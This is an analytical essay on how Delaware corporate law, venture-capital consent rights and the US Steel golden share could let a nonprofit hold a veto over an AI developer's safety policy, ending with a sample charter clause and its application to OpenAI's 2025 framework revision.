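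Laster then applied the test from a 1956 case, *Abercrombie v. Davies*, under which an agreement fails if it substantially stops directors from using their own best judgment. The 18 approval requirements, taken together, failed because they covered nearly everything a board does. Laster said that "the power to review is the power to decide", rejecting the company's argument that Moelis could only block decisions.

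The court did not decide whether a shorter list would have been lawful. A contract covering only a safety policy might have been upheld, although an AI developer's safety policy can determine when its main product goes on sale.

Laster thought Moelis had made a mistake of form. Moelis could have put most of these rights in the charter, and the board could still give them to him by issuing preferred stock, which could be "a single golden share". Laster acknowledged that some people might find it bizarre for the law to forbid in a contract what it allows in a charter.

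### The legislature's answer

The Delaware General Assembly allowed such contracts through *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which was introduced on 23 May and became law on 17 July. Zeberkiewicz (2024) explains in *2024 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* that the act took effect on 1 August and applied to existing and new contracts, but not to lawsuits already under way. The Moelis case therefore continued under the old law.

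The new section 122(18), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter II. Powers*, lets a company make governance contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). The company may promise to act, to refrain from acting, or to get a named person's consent before acting. The board sets the minimum the company must receive in return. OpenAI's agreement to give its nonprofit's safety committee an approval right appears to be such a contract, since the nonprofit is a stockholder.

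An important exception is that a company cannot be held to a contract term that conflicts with its charter, or that would be unlawful if the charter contained it. So if the Class S veto were in the charter, an investor could not enforce a contract requiring the company to release a model under a policy the nonprofit had refused to approve. But if the veto were only in a contract, the board and the common stockholders could try to defeat it by amending the charter to prohibit outside approval of the safety policy. A charter clause that only gave the board power over the policy would not defeat the veto, because under the statute such clauses do not create a conflict.

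### For and against contractual vetoes

Supporters of the amendment could point to how many companies the 2024 decision affected. It cast doubt on thousands of agreements that gave founders and private equity firms a say over board decisions, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* by Neff, Gerber and colleagues. Investors had paid for shares assuming these agreements were valid. Public stockholders often knew about them too, and Moelis & Company had disclosed its agreement in its prospectus. The decision also encouraged some companies to consider leaving Delaware, according to *Stockholders Agreements* (2026), a DealLawyers.com blog post that calls the amendments "significant & controversial".

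The main objection to a contract is that a board can now use one to give away much of its power without asking the stockholders. A board can do something similar with blank-check stock, but only if the charter has authorised it. A contract can also preserve a founder's control long after the founder has sold most of the shares that once justified it.

Goosehead Insurance shows why that worries investors. Its founders' approval rights lasted as long as they owned at least 10% of the common stock. In September 2022, after they had sold enough stock to lose their majority of the votes, the company made their 30-year-old son its chief financial officer. The publicly traded shares fell more than 21% in a day, according to Laster's summary of the case at the settlement stage in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc.* (2026). A stockholder sued soon afterwards.

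Both arguments apply to a safety veto. A sympathetic board could give a nonprofit a contractual veto within days, without persuading investors, but a less sympathetic board could just as quickly promise a large investor a say over safety spending. The objection about founders is weaker against a nonprofit that never had an economic stake to sell, though stockholders could still complain that they were never asked to approve the veto.

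### The Supreme Court's 2026 decision

On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the pension fund had waited too long to sue. Justice Gary Traynor wrote the opinion, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026). *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the reversal also spared the company a $6 million legal bill.

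The court did not decide whether the approval rights violated section 141(a). It also avoided discussing section 122(18) in substance, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026). In *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis, Holding Claims Regarding Stockholder Agreement Are Time-Barred* (2026), Cooley expects the decision to make similar challenges harder in practice.

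The court's reasoning is more useful than its result to someone designing a veto. Delay is no defence if an act is void, meaning it never had legal effect. The justices therefore had to decide whether the agreement was void or only voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenges it. They held that it was at most voidable, because the company could lawfully have put each of the disputed terms in its charter.

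Laster, whose ruling the court had reversed, worked out the consequences in June 2026 when he approved a settlement in the Goosehead case. In his reading, a charter can contain a long list of approval rights, including rights over the details of the business. It can also require approval before the board acts, even on mergers and charter amendments, where the statute normally requires the board to act first. In 2024 he had warned that some of these restrictions might be invalid even in a charter.

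If Laster is right, a charter veto over one safety policy should be well within the law. The nonprofit could require the board to get its consent before adopting a looser policy. But Laster is a trial judge interpreting an opinion that expressly declined to assess whether the Moelis terms were enforceable. The Supreme Court could take a narrower view if somebody promptly challenged a real charter veto.

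### What a charter still cannot do

A charter term cannot override a mandatory statute or settled public policy, and a company cannot make its charter permanently unamendable. The board and stockholders can always change it by the proper procedure, a merger can replace it, and the legislature can change the law that applies to it. A class vote comes close to permanence because it can block most amendments unless a particular holder consents. But the legislature passed section 122(18) in only eight weeks, and a determined industry might persuade it to restrict safety vetoes as well.

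The directors' duty of loyalty is the most important remaining limit. Under section 102(b)(7), a charter can excuse directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyal ones, intentional misconduct or acts in bad faith. If the Class S directors issued the share to a friendly nonprofit mainly to protect their own jobs, the stockholders could sue them for issuing it even if its terms were valid. In the Goosehead settlement, the stockholders likewise gave up their claims that certain terms were invalid on their face, but could still sue over breaches of fiduciary duty.

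It is less clear whether directors could cite their duties to justify ignoring a charter veto. They might argue that a safety test was ruining the company and that loyalty to the stockholders required them to drop it. The Moelis decision suggests that this argument would fail. One of the disputed terms required the board to recommend the founder's candidates, whatever the directors thought of them. In 2024 Laster thought this term conflicted with their duty to be honest with stockholders, but the Supreme Court held that the charter could have included it. Laster concluded that a charter which limits the board's powers must also adjust the duties that come with those powers.

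On that view, directors who kept the test because the nonprofit refused its consent would not be disloyal, even if the share price fell. Their ordinary duties would still apply to everything the charter left to them, including what they told the nonprofit. The limit on excusing misconduct helps the nonprofit, because directors who deliberately concealed a looser policy could be personally liable.

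A contract makes it easier than a charter provision does for directors to argue that their fiduciary duties override the veto. Section 122(18) overrides the rule that the board manages the company, but its text does not mention fiduciary duties. The company's lawyers may also ask for an explicit exception like the one in the Goosehead settlement, which lets the board act without the founders' approval if the directors reasonably determine that their duties require it. The board must normally give the founders notice and a hearing first, and the founders can challenge the decision in court. An AI developer's board could use such an exception if a rival were about to overtake the company, and the model might be public before a judge heard the case.

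### The three documents compared

A veto could also go in the company's bylaws, but this is the weakest choice. Section 141(a) allows exceptions to the board's authority in the statute or the charter and does not mention bylaws.

| Question | Charter | Contract | Bylaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The board and a majority of the voting shares, plus the special class if the change would harm its rights | The company and the holder, without a stockholder vote | The stockholders, and the board too if the charter allows it |
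| Can the public read it? | Yes, the state keeps it as a public record | Only if the parties or securities rules disclose it | Usually only at listed companies, since the state does not require filing |
| Can directors cite their duties to escape it? | Probably not, on Laster's reading | Possibly, especially if it contains an exception for fiduciary duties | They may not need to, because a bylaw probably cannot take the decision from them |
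| What can a court do about a breach? | Block the decision or set it aside | Award damages or order the company to comply, depending on the contract and its governing law | Set aside a decision that breached a valid bylaw |

### Where the Class S veto belongs

If the Class S nonprofit has only a contract, a board that wants to drop an expensive test might breach the contract and offer to pay damages. The damages would be very small, because the nonprofit loses almost no money when the company drops a test. The contract would therefore need a clause in which the company accepts that a court may order it to comply.

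The board could also persuade the nonprofit to give up a contractual veto. The two sides could sign the change privately, and stockholders and the public might not learn of it for months. Removing a charter veto would require the nonprofit's consent, a board resolution, a stockholder vote and a public filing. Those steps would make it harder to abolish the veto quietly, but a compliant nonprofit could still approve one bad policy change after another.

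A contract is better for the details of the nonprofit's supporting rights. The nonprofit needs prompt notice of proposed changes, access to test results, a budget and perhaps the right to send in investigators. Some of these details would help attackers or competitors if they appeared in a public charter. Laster also doubts that the terms of preferred stock can impose promises of this kind on a board, whereas section 122(18) expressly allows them in a contract.

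The Class S company should therefore put the veto in its charter and these promises in a contract with the nonprofit. The nonprofit would qualify as a party under section 122(18) because it owns the Class S share. The contract should also preserve the nonprofit's rights to information and funding during a dispute, since a board that wanted to loosen the policy would otherwise have an incentive to cut them off.

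## Extending consent rights from deals to operations

A charter veto over a safety policy would probably be lawful in Delaware, but investors would find it unusual. Most class vetoes cover rare events such as mergers and leave the directors to run the business. The US government went much further in 2025, when it took a golden share in US Steel that lets it block pay cuts and the closure of a particular plant.

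### What venture investors ask for

The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), an American trade body, publishes model documents for investments in young companies. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents* (2024) describes them as the industry standard, though investors and founders negotiate changes. The September 2023 edition of the model charter, NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, has ten protective provisions, some of them optional. Each bars the company from doing something unless the holders of an agreed proportion of the preferred stock consent.

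Most of the ten are structural, meaning they concern who owns the company, what rights the shares carry or who sits on the board. A few are operational and concern how the company spends its money or runs its business. The NVCA put most operational matters in a separate contract, the investors' rights agreement. The April 2024 edition listed nine matters that needed approval from the directors whom the preferred stockholders elect (NVCA, 2024).

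| Matter | Kind | Whose approval the model documents required |
|---|---|---|
| Merger, sale or liquidation of the company | Structural | Preferred stockholders |
| Changes to the charter or bylaws | Structural | Preferred stockholders, sometimes only if the change harms them |
| New stock ranking equal to or above theirs | Structural | Preferred stockholders |
| Number of directors | Structural | Preferred stockholders (optional) |
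| Dividends and share buybacks | Structural | Preferred stockholders, with exceptions |
| Borrowing | Operational | Preferred stockholders above a set amount, or the board instead; the investors' directors for unbudgeted debt |
| New employee share plans | Operational | Preferred stockholders, unless the board approves (optional) |
| Significant changes to the annual budget | Operational | The investors' directors |
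| Hiring, dismissing and paying top executives | Operational | The investors' directors |
| Selling or licensing important technology | Operational | The investors' directors |

The NVCA revised all these documents in October 2025. The new investors' rights agreement from NVCA (2025) no longer lists the nine matters. It still stops a subsidiary from doing anything that would need the approval of particular directors at the parent company, so the approval requirements have presumably moved to another document.

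Practice guides give a rough idea of how common each kind of right is. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025) lists five kinds of action, all structural, that customarily need the preferred stockholders' approval: mergers and asset sales, liquidation, new stock of equal or higher rank, harmful charter amendments, and dividends. According to Built In's *Founders' Cheatsheet*, the list of actions needing consent tends to be shorter in a company's first funding rounds, because consents create administrative work and legal bills, and it grows as later investors arrive.

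### Why directors often hold the operational rights

Giving the decision to an investor's director is a compromise between asking all the preferred stockholders and holding an ordinary board vote. Mondaq's *Moelis Decision Impact On Venture-Backed Companies* notes that the "stockholder veto rights" in the 2024 agreement were really board decisions for this reason. Board approval is usually quicker, and the director already knows the business.

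The director also owes fiduciary duties, whereas an investor voting its own shares can generally vote in its own interest. Suppose a company wants to borrow $50 million to buy computer chips. The investor's director should approve the loan if it is good for the company, even if the investor would rather the company raised the money by selling the investor more shares. If the consent right belongs to the investor, the investor can refuse the loan for that reason alone.

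Morrison Foerster reports that more aggressive investors push for stockholder approval of operational matters, often citing the difference in duties. Managers have sometimes pushed to move stockholder vetoes from the charter to a private agreement so that the public cannot see how much control they have given away.

For the same reason, the Class S nonprofit should hold its veto as a stockholder rather than through a director, though it would still have to follow its own charitable purpose.

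### The US Steel golden share

The Japanese company Nippon Steel completed its purchase of US Steel for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. President Trump's order on the deal required a national security agreement, under which US Steel issued a golden share to the US government. The agreement is not public, according to the law firm Weil, but US Steel's charter contains the consent rights. Golden shares are rare in the United States, according to Holland & Knight (2025).

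The share also lets the government appoint and remove one independent director. The consent rights are much broader than those investors normally get, and Newsio (2025) reports that US Steel needs written consent for actions including:

- closing its Granite City Works in Illinois, through 2027;
- cutting employees' base salaries, through 2030;
- reducing, waiving or delaying $10.8 billion of promised capital investment;
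- buying an American business that competes with US Steel or its suppliers.

Only the last of these resembles an ordinary veto over deals. The others cover decisions about plants, pay and spending that a company's managers usually make with their board.

The charter gives the power to Trump by name. While he is president, consent must come from him or someone he designates, and at any other time it must come from the Treasury and Commerce departments. When Spotlight PA (2025) asked about this wording, the White House replied that the share belonged to "whoever the president is", which does not match the charter. David McCall, president of the United Steelworkers union, said Trump had "assumed a startling degree of personal power over a corporation".

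In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), the president designated William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, to exercise the consent rights. He appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the same department, as the government's director. Both appointments last as long as the men work for the government, unless the president decides otherwise.

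### Granite City and after

The government had already used its power by then. In September 2025, only three months after the purchase closed, Trump stopped US Steel from shutting down the Granite City plant (Paoli, 2025, *Trump is already wielding his ‘golden share’ authority at U.S. Steel*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

This is good evidence that an operational veto can change a company's decision quickly, but weaker evidence that the change will last. The specific protection for Granite City ends after 2027, so the government may have only postponed a closure. A veto also cannot make a plant competitive.

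In June 2026, US Steel announced plans to spend up to $2.5 billion on its Mon Valley Works in Pennsylvania, as part of the $11 billion it had promised to invest in the United States by 2028 (Dufalla, 2026, *U.S. Steel pledges up to $2.5 billion in upgrades*). The consent right over delays gives the government a way to hold the company to such promises, but the company also had commercial reasons to invest. The plans include a new mill to replace an 87-year-old one.

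The share also became an issue in talks between US Steel and the union over a new labour contract. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reported that the national security agreement was complicating labour relations at US Steel and at Cleveland-Cliffs, a competitor negotiating with the same union. Noah (2026), in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*, argued that the share had put Trump in a difficult position. A holder that can block plant closures and pay cuts is likely to get some of the blame for any that go ahead, and may have to take sides in disputes it would rather avoid.

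The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 19 November 2026, according to *USW says it's reached a tentative contract agreement with U.S. Steel* (Weiss, 2026). The union said the deal included $4.5 billion of investment in plants where it represents the workers (*United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract*, Inside INdiana Business, 2026).

An AI nonprofit would struggle to obtain rights this broad. The government could demand them because Nippon Steel needed its approval for the purchase. US Steel also has a single owner now, which bears the whole cost of a refusal and accepted that risk when it closed the deal. A listed AI developer has many stockholders who might sell their shares, or vote against creating the veto, if they expected frequent refusals.

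### Why operational vetoes are rare

A company may consider a merger once in several years, but it hires people, signs contracts and changes its products all the time. If each of these decisions needs outside consent, the company has to prepare a request and wait for an answer, and the holder of the consent right has to employ people to read the requests. Some decisions cannot wait that long. For example, a developer that finds a security flaw in a model may need to release a corrected version the same day.

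Operational decisions are also hard to define. Older versions of the NVCA's agreement required approval to "change the principal business of the Company" or to enter new lines of business. The NVCA replaced both phrases with a test based on significant changes to the budget, because they were ambiguous and hard to administer. The new test is clearer, but a company could change direction considerably without changing its total spending. An AI developer could also save money by dropping a safety test, so a budget limit alone would be a poor substitute for a veto over the policy.

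The holder needs inside information to judge such decisions. Under the NVCA's 2025 agreement, large investors receive quarterly accounts within 45 days and the annual budget, and can inspect the company's books and question its officers. That is probably enough to judge a loan, but it would not help much with a dispute over whether a model can assist in making a biological weapon, especially since the company may withhold trade secrets and other confidential information. These rights also end when the company lists on a stock exchange, so the Class S nonprofit would need a contract that continues after that.

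Every request for consent gives the holder a chance to ask for something else. The British government used its Britoil share this way to obtain promises from BP on exploration and employment. An investor with a veto over executive appointments could refuse to approve a new finance chief until the company offered it a better price on the next share issue. Investors can do this with a merger veto too, but an operational veto gives them many more opportunities. If a nonprofit held one, other stockholders would reasonably worry about what it would ask for next.

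A holder with many operational vetoes also risks taking on the fiduciary duties of a controlling stockholder, as happened to the investor in a Delaware case about the software company Basho.

### The case for a veto over the policy

Supporters of a safety veto can reply that most of these problems come from approving individual decisions, whereas a policy sets the rules for many decisions and changes less often. Of Anthropic's three policy revisions between February and May 2026, only the first clearly loosened the policy, and whether the last did is debatable. A holder with a veto over loosening might have had to give or refuse consent once or twice in those four months.

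The NVCA's 2025 agreement draws a similar line for ordinary corporate policies. The company adopts an agreed set of governance policies, and any significant amendment or waiver needs the board's approval, plus any further vote that the policy itself requires. Managers do not have to ask the board about decisions that follow the policies. The Class S veto would work much the same way, but would require the nonprofit's consent as well as the board's.

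Refusing a policy change is also less disruptive than refusing a release. If the nonprofit needs two weeks to consider a looser rule, the company can keep releasing models that comply with the old policy. But each finished model has to wait for the nonprofit's decision if the nonprofit must approve every release.

### Counting the consents

Suppose the Class S company releases three new models and nine smaller updates in a year. It revises its safety policy four times, but only two of the revisions loosen the policy. It also wants to exempt one new model from one test.

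The nonprofit eventually approves every request. It takes ten working days to review a new model, a looser policy or an exception, and two to review an update. The company submits the two policy revisions early enough that no release depends on them, but it cannot release the new model that needs the exception until the nonprofit answers.

| | Veto over loosening the policy | Veto over every release |
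|---|---|---|
| Consents for policy revisions | 2 | 0 |
| Consents for exceptions | 1 | 0 |
| Consents for new models | 0 | 3 |
| Consents for updates | 0 | 9 |
| Total consents | 3 | 12 |
| Review time | 3 × 10 = 30 working days | (3 × 10) + (9 × 2) = 48 working days |
| Delay to releases | 10 working days | 48 working days |

The two vetoes differ less in review time than in delay, because most of the policy reviews don't delay anything. If each working day of delay cost the company $3 million, the policy veto would cost $30 million a year and the release veto $144 million. The company could reduce both figures by sending material to the nonprofit while still running its own tests.

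The gap widens if the company releases updates more often. With one update a week, or 52 a year, the release veto would require 55 consents and 134 working days of review. The policy veto would still require three consents, as long as the updates complied with the policy.

The policy veto takes a little more work than the table shows. The nonprofit would have to read all four revisions to check that the two supposedly harmless ones did not loosen anything, so the definition of a loosening would affect the amount of work as well as the protection. If the clause covered every revision, the company would need five consents a year instead of three, including two for changes that might make the policy stricter.

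### What the cheaper veto misses

The policy veto is less burdensome partly because it covers fewer decisions. A veto over releases would also give the nonprofit a chance to catch a lenient reading of a threshold or a badly run test, if it had the test results and people who understood them.

The company could also keep the number of consent requests low by writing a vague policy. A policy that required only "appropriate testing" might not need amending for years, but the nonprofit's veto would protect almost nothing. The company might move test designs and thresholds into internal guidelines for the same reason. The number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how well the veto works.

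Each policy decision also matters more than a typical release decision, because a looser rule can apply to every later model. The company would therefore have a stronger reason to press for consent or offer something valuable in exchange. Three difficult negotiations a year could put more pressure on the nonprofit than nine routine approvals of small updates.

One compromise is to require consent for a release only if the model reaches a specified level of danger. If one of the three new models reached that level, the company would need four consents a year in total. If a different model needed the exception, the delay to releases would rise from 10 to 20 working days. But the company would have a reason to decide that a model fell just below the threshold, an incentive that Anthropic saw in its own old policy.

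The Class S company could instead give the nonprofit the power to halt releases, as OpenAI's safety committee can. The charter would require the company to notify the nonprofit of all twelve releases, and each would go ahead after a short waiting period unless the nonprofit stopped it. The nonprofit could then spend its time on the few models that worried it, and the company would not need a signature for every minor update.

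The power to halt releases would work well alongside a veto over loosening the policy. The nonprofit would need enough staff to respond before the waiting period ended, and the company would need an exception for urgent security fixes. Investors might still object to it, but they would probably find it easier to accept than a requirement for consent to all twelve.

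## Drafting the trigger for changes to a safety policy

A veto over loosening the safety policy burdens a company much less than a veto over every release, but it only works if the company can't easily get around the definition of loosening. The lawyers for the hypothetical Class S company would first have to identify the text that the veto protects, then describe the changes that need the nonprofit's consent and decide what happens in an emergency or a disagreement.

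### Which text the veto protects

The lawyers could copy the whole safety policy, as it stands on a particular date, into the charter. Nobody could then dispute the wording, but every later edit would be a charter amendment requiring a stockholder vote. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, according to the log in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the last version included corrections of typing errors. A listed company would not want to hold five stockholder votes in five months, especially for corrections that minor.

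The lawyers could instead leave the policy outside the charter and have the charter refer to it. Sections 102(d) and 151(a) of the Delaware Code let charter terms depend on outside facts, but the text of a document may not count as such a fact. In a 2024 case about the software company N-Able, Laster rejected the argument that section 102(d) lets a charter incorporate a private stockholders' agreement by reference.

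A charter can still use an outside document to settle a narrow factual question. The dating company Bumble gives most shares one vote each, or ten if the owner is a party to a certain stockholders' agreement. The Delaware Court of Chancery upheld this in *Colon v. Bumble*. Bumble's charter itself states the number of votes, and a reader needs the agreement only to find out who gets ten.

The Class S charter should therefore state the prohibition itself and rely on outside documents as little as possible. A short schedule in the charter could list the protected commitments, and the nonprofit would certify which dated version of the policy contains the current thresholds and safeguards. The statute expressly allows the charter to depend on a decision by a body, and the nonprofit's certification is such a decision. A court might still object that the thresholds are in an outside document, so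 the most important ones should be in the schedule.

The schedule also has to cover rules that no law requires. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could drop those practices without breaking the law, so a veto matters more for them than for rules the law already requires.

### Why gaps favour the company

Delaware courts read the special rights of preferred stock strictly. In the leading case, *Rothschild v. Liggett* (1984), Liggett's charter entitled preferred stockholders to $100 a share on "any liquidation of the assets of the Corporation". Grand Metropolitan took over Liggett through a tender offer and a merger that paid the remaining stockholders in cash. The preferred stockholders got $70 a share, according to Quimbee's *Rothschild International Corp. v. Liggett Group, Inc*.

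They argued that they were owed the other $30 because the merger had ended their investment just as a liquidation would have, but they lost. According to LexPlug's *Rothschild International Corp. v. Liggett Group Inc*, a merger of this kind is legally different from a liquidation, and preferred stockholders have only the rights that the charter expressly gives them.

The same approach applies to consent rights. In a 2011 case, an investor called Fletcher held preferred stock that gave it the right to consent to certain actions by ION Geophysical. The court dismissed Fletcher's claim that ION had breached this right. Potter Anderson's *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. Ion Geophysical Corp., et al* explains that courts will not extend such a right beyond its clear words, even if the company deliberately avoided triggering it.

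If the Class S veto covered only "amendments" to the safety policy, the board could keep the policy's text and issue a note reinterpreting it. Even if the nonprofit proved that the board did this to avoid asking for consent, that probably would not help under the Fletcher decision.

Courts can sometimes still enforce an unclear clause. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Interprets Preferred Stock Rights* reports that a 2018 decision resolved doubts against the preferred stock. But the law firm's *Court of Chancery Authorizes Use of Extrinsic Evidence to Construe Preferred Stock* adds that judges may consider evidence from outside the document when a term is ambiguous. The nonprofit should therefore keep the drafts and correspondence that show what both sides meant. It would be safer still for the clause to name every kind of loosening.

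### Four possible triggers

The broadest trigger requires consent for any amendment to the policy. It is easy to apply, because anyone can compare the old and new versions. But the company would need permission even to correct a spelling mistake or add a test, and the trigger would not cover anything the company does without editing the policy.

A second option is to require consent for any "material adverse change", a phrase from business contracts. This exempts trivial edits, but a company could make ten small changes and call each one immaterial. The word "adverse" is a bigger problem, because the clause has to say what the change harms. The Class S share pays nothing, so the company could argue that no change to a safety test is adverse to its holder.

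The charter could instead list particular commitments, such as testing every new model for biological weapons risks, and let the company edit the rest of the policy freely. The list gives a court something definite to enforce. But under strict construction, a list that leaves out cybersecurity, for example, gives the nonprofit no say over cybersecurity tests.

An outcome test applies to what the company does rather than to the wording of its policy. For example, the charter might forbid the release of any model above a stated risk level without named safeguards. The company could not avoid this restriction by rewriting or misreading its policy. But somebody has to decide whether a model is above that level, and the named safeguards may become outdated. A company that invented a better safeguard would still need consent to replace the old one.

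The table applies each trigger to four real changes and two possible ones.

| Change | Any amendment | Material adverse change | Listed commitments | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic corrects typing errors (July 2026) | Consent needed | No consent | No consent | No consent |
| Anthropic lets its Trust approve outside reviewers (April 2026) | Consent needed | No consent | No consent | No consent |
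| Anthropic shares full risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance (July 2026) | Consent needed | Disputed | Only if the list covers internal reporting | No consent |
| OpenAI allows itself to lower safeguards after a competitor's release (April 2025) | Consent needed | Disputed, because no safeguard changes yet | Consent needed if the list covers safeguards | No consent until a model lacks a named safeguard |
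| An officer reads a threshold leniently | No consent | Probably no consent | Only if the list covers interpretations | Consent needed if the model is really above the level |
| Staff skip a required test | No consent | No consent | Only if the list covers conduct | Only if the model also lacks a named safeguard |

Combining a list of commitments with an outcome test covers the most important cases without catching harmless edits. The list protects the commitments against changes, and the outcome test stops the company from ignoring them.

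### Loosening without an edit

Exceptions are the easiest of these cases to draft for. The clause can treat a waiver for one model like a change to the rule, since both let the company do something the rule forbade.

Reinterpretation is harder because somebody has to interpret a policy every day. Anthropic gives this job to its Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The Class S company could let such an officer make routine decisions, but require that the nonprofit receive a written record of any new reading of a protected commitment before anyone relies on that reading.

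OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows how much can depend on how a company interprets the "Critical" rule, which halts development only until the company has specified safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI described stricter security controls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused only the Astra activities that did not yet meet them.

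Later that month, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for its latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

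These steps may well have complied with the framework, because OpenAI had specified new safeguards. But someone who expected all work on Astra to stop would have been mistaken, and a nonprofit with a veto over amendments would have had no amendment to veto. The Class S schedule should state which activities must stop, whether safeguards must be working or only specified, and what happens when the company can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold.

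A commitment can also lapse. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any model reached the Critical level. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the August announcement about Astra. OpenAI broke no promise, because it had only stated an expectation. A protected commitment has to be worded as a "must", and it should stay in force until the nonprofit agrees to end it.

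A company may keep a rule but stop enforcing it, perhaps by removing the people who apply it. Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A trigger that covers conduct would apply if required tests stopped, whatever happened to the team. It would not prevent the company from cutting the team so far that the tests became careless.

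The wording must also cover models before release. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs. It acknowledged that this monitoring did not include every training run or use of a model with tools. "Deployment" may therefore be too narrow for the Class S charter, which should refer to training, testing, internal use and release. The charter should also bind every company that the developer controls, so that the developer cannot avoid the restriction by acting through a subsidiary.

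### Who decides, and how quickly

Companies and outsiders can disagree in good faith about whether a change loosens a policy. For example, Anthropic's May 2026 revision changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The February text covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. The May text covers models that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

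That looks harder for a model to reach, which would loosen the policy. But the February threshold concerned weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons that could do comparable damage, which tightens the policy. Comparing the wording can't settle the overall effect, because it depends on which models meet the new threshold.

The company's own description of a change may not settle whether it is substantive either. Anthropic called its revision of 2 April 2026 "mostly clarificatory" but acknowledged some substantive changes to its threshold for automated AI research. It revised that threshold again in July. Under the July text, the threshold is not crossed if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

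For example, suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, but this does not cross the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which a steady rate does not show. The argument is reasonable, but the revision also resolved a doubtful case in the way that creates fewer obligations for the company.

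The Class S charter could let the board decide whether a change needs consent, but the board would then be judging its own request. An independent expert would be more neutral, though finding one who understands the tests and has no ties to the industry could take weeks. Letting the nonprofit decide would be quickest, and Delaware's rule on outside facts allows it. A good-faith requirement would let the company go to court if the nonprofit called an obvious improvement a loosening in order to extract another concession.

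The deadline should be short for minor edits and longer for changes that loosen the policy. The company could treat a change as harmless if the nonprofit doesn't respond within five business days of receiving a full description of it. If the nonprofit decides that the change loosens the policy, it could have twenty business days to consent, and silence would count as refusal, unlike in Belgium.

Emergencies need a separate rule. The company never needs consent to tighten a safeguard, but it may sometimes have to loosen one quickly, such as by skipping a slow test to fix a dangerous security flaw. The charter could allow this without consent for a few days. The emergency rule should not let the company release a model for download, because the company could not recall the model afterwards.

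### A sample clause

The following clause combines these choices in fewer than 150 words.

> 1. Without the Class S holder's prior written consent, neither the Corporation nor any entity it controls may:
>
>    (a) change, replace, waive, suspend, reinterpret or let lapse a Protected Commitment in a way that permits anything it forbade or made conditional; or
>
>    (b) train, test, use or release a model without the safeguards a Protected Commitment requires.
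>
> 2. Protected Commitments are those listed in the Schedule, with the thresholds and safeguards in the Policy version the holder last certified.
>
> 3. The Corporation must notify the holder of every proposed change, exception or interpretation. The holder decides in good faith whether paragraph 1(a) applies. If the holder does not respond within five business days after complete notice, paragraph 1(a) does not apply.
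>
> 4. If paragraph 1(a) applies and the holder does not respond within twenty business days, consent is refused.
>
> 5. The Corporation may act before obtaining consent only to prevent imminent severe harm, and for no more than ten business days.

Suppose the schedule contains four commitments. The company must test every new model for a list of dangers, keep specified safeguards in place for any model above a stated risk level, stop training a model if those safeguards are not ready, and send the nonprofit the test results.

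The company could still exploit the clause by calling a competitor's coming release an "imminent severe harm" or by declaring one emergency after another. The schedule should rule out both, and should also exclude downloadable releases from paragraph 5. The nonprofit could also miss a harmful change among dozens of routine notices and lose its chance to object after five days.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

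On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its first Preparedness Framework, which it had published in December 2023. It gave four main reasons: stronger models would need more planning, more frequent releases required tests that could keep up, it wanted to share its latest thinking with a growing number of developers, and it had learned from experience.

The most disputed addition allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

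The table applies the sample clause to this revision, on the assumption that the schedule had protected the equivalent parts of the 2023 framework.

| Change | Does the company need consent? |
|---|---|
| Persuasion is no longer a tracked danger | Yes, because the company may stop testing for it |
| Nuclear and radiological risks move to a research category | Yes, for the same reason |
| OpenAI may lower safeguards in response to a competitor | Yes, because an unconditional requirement becomes conditional |
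| New rules replace the limit on releasing models above "medium" risk | The nonprofit would decide |
| The framework adds safeguards for large-scale internal use of some models | No, because this tightens the policy |
| Safety drills become a lower priority | No, because the schedule doesn't mention them |

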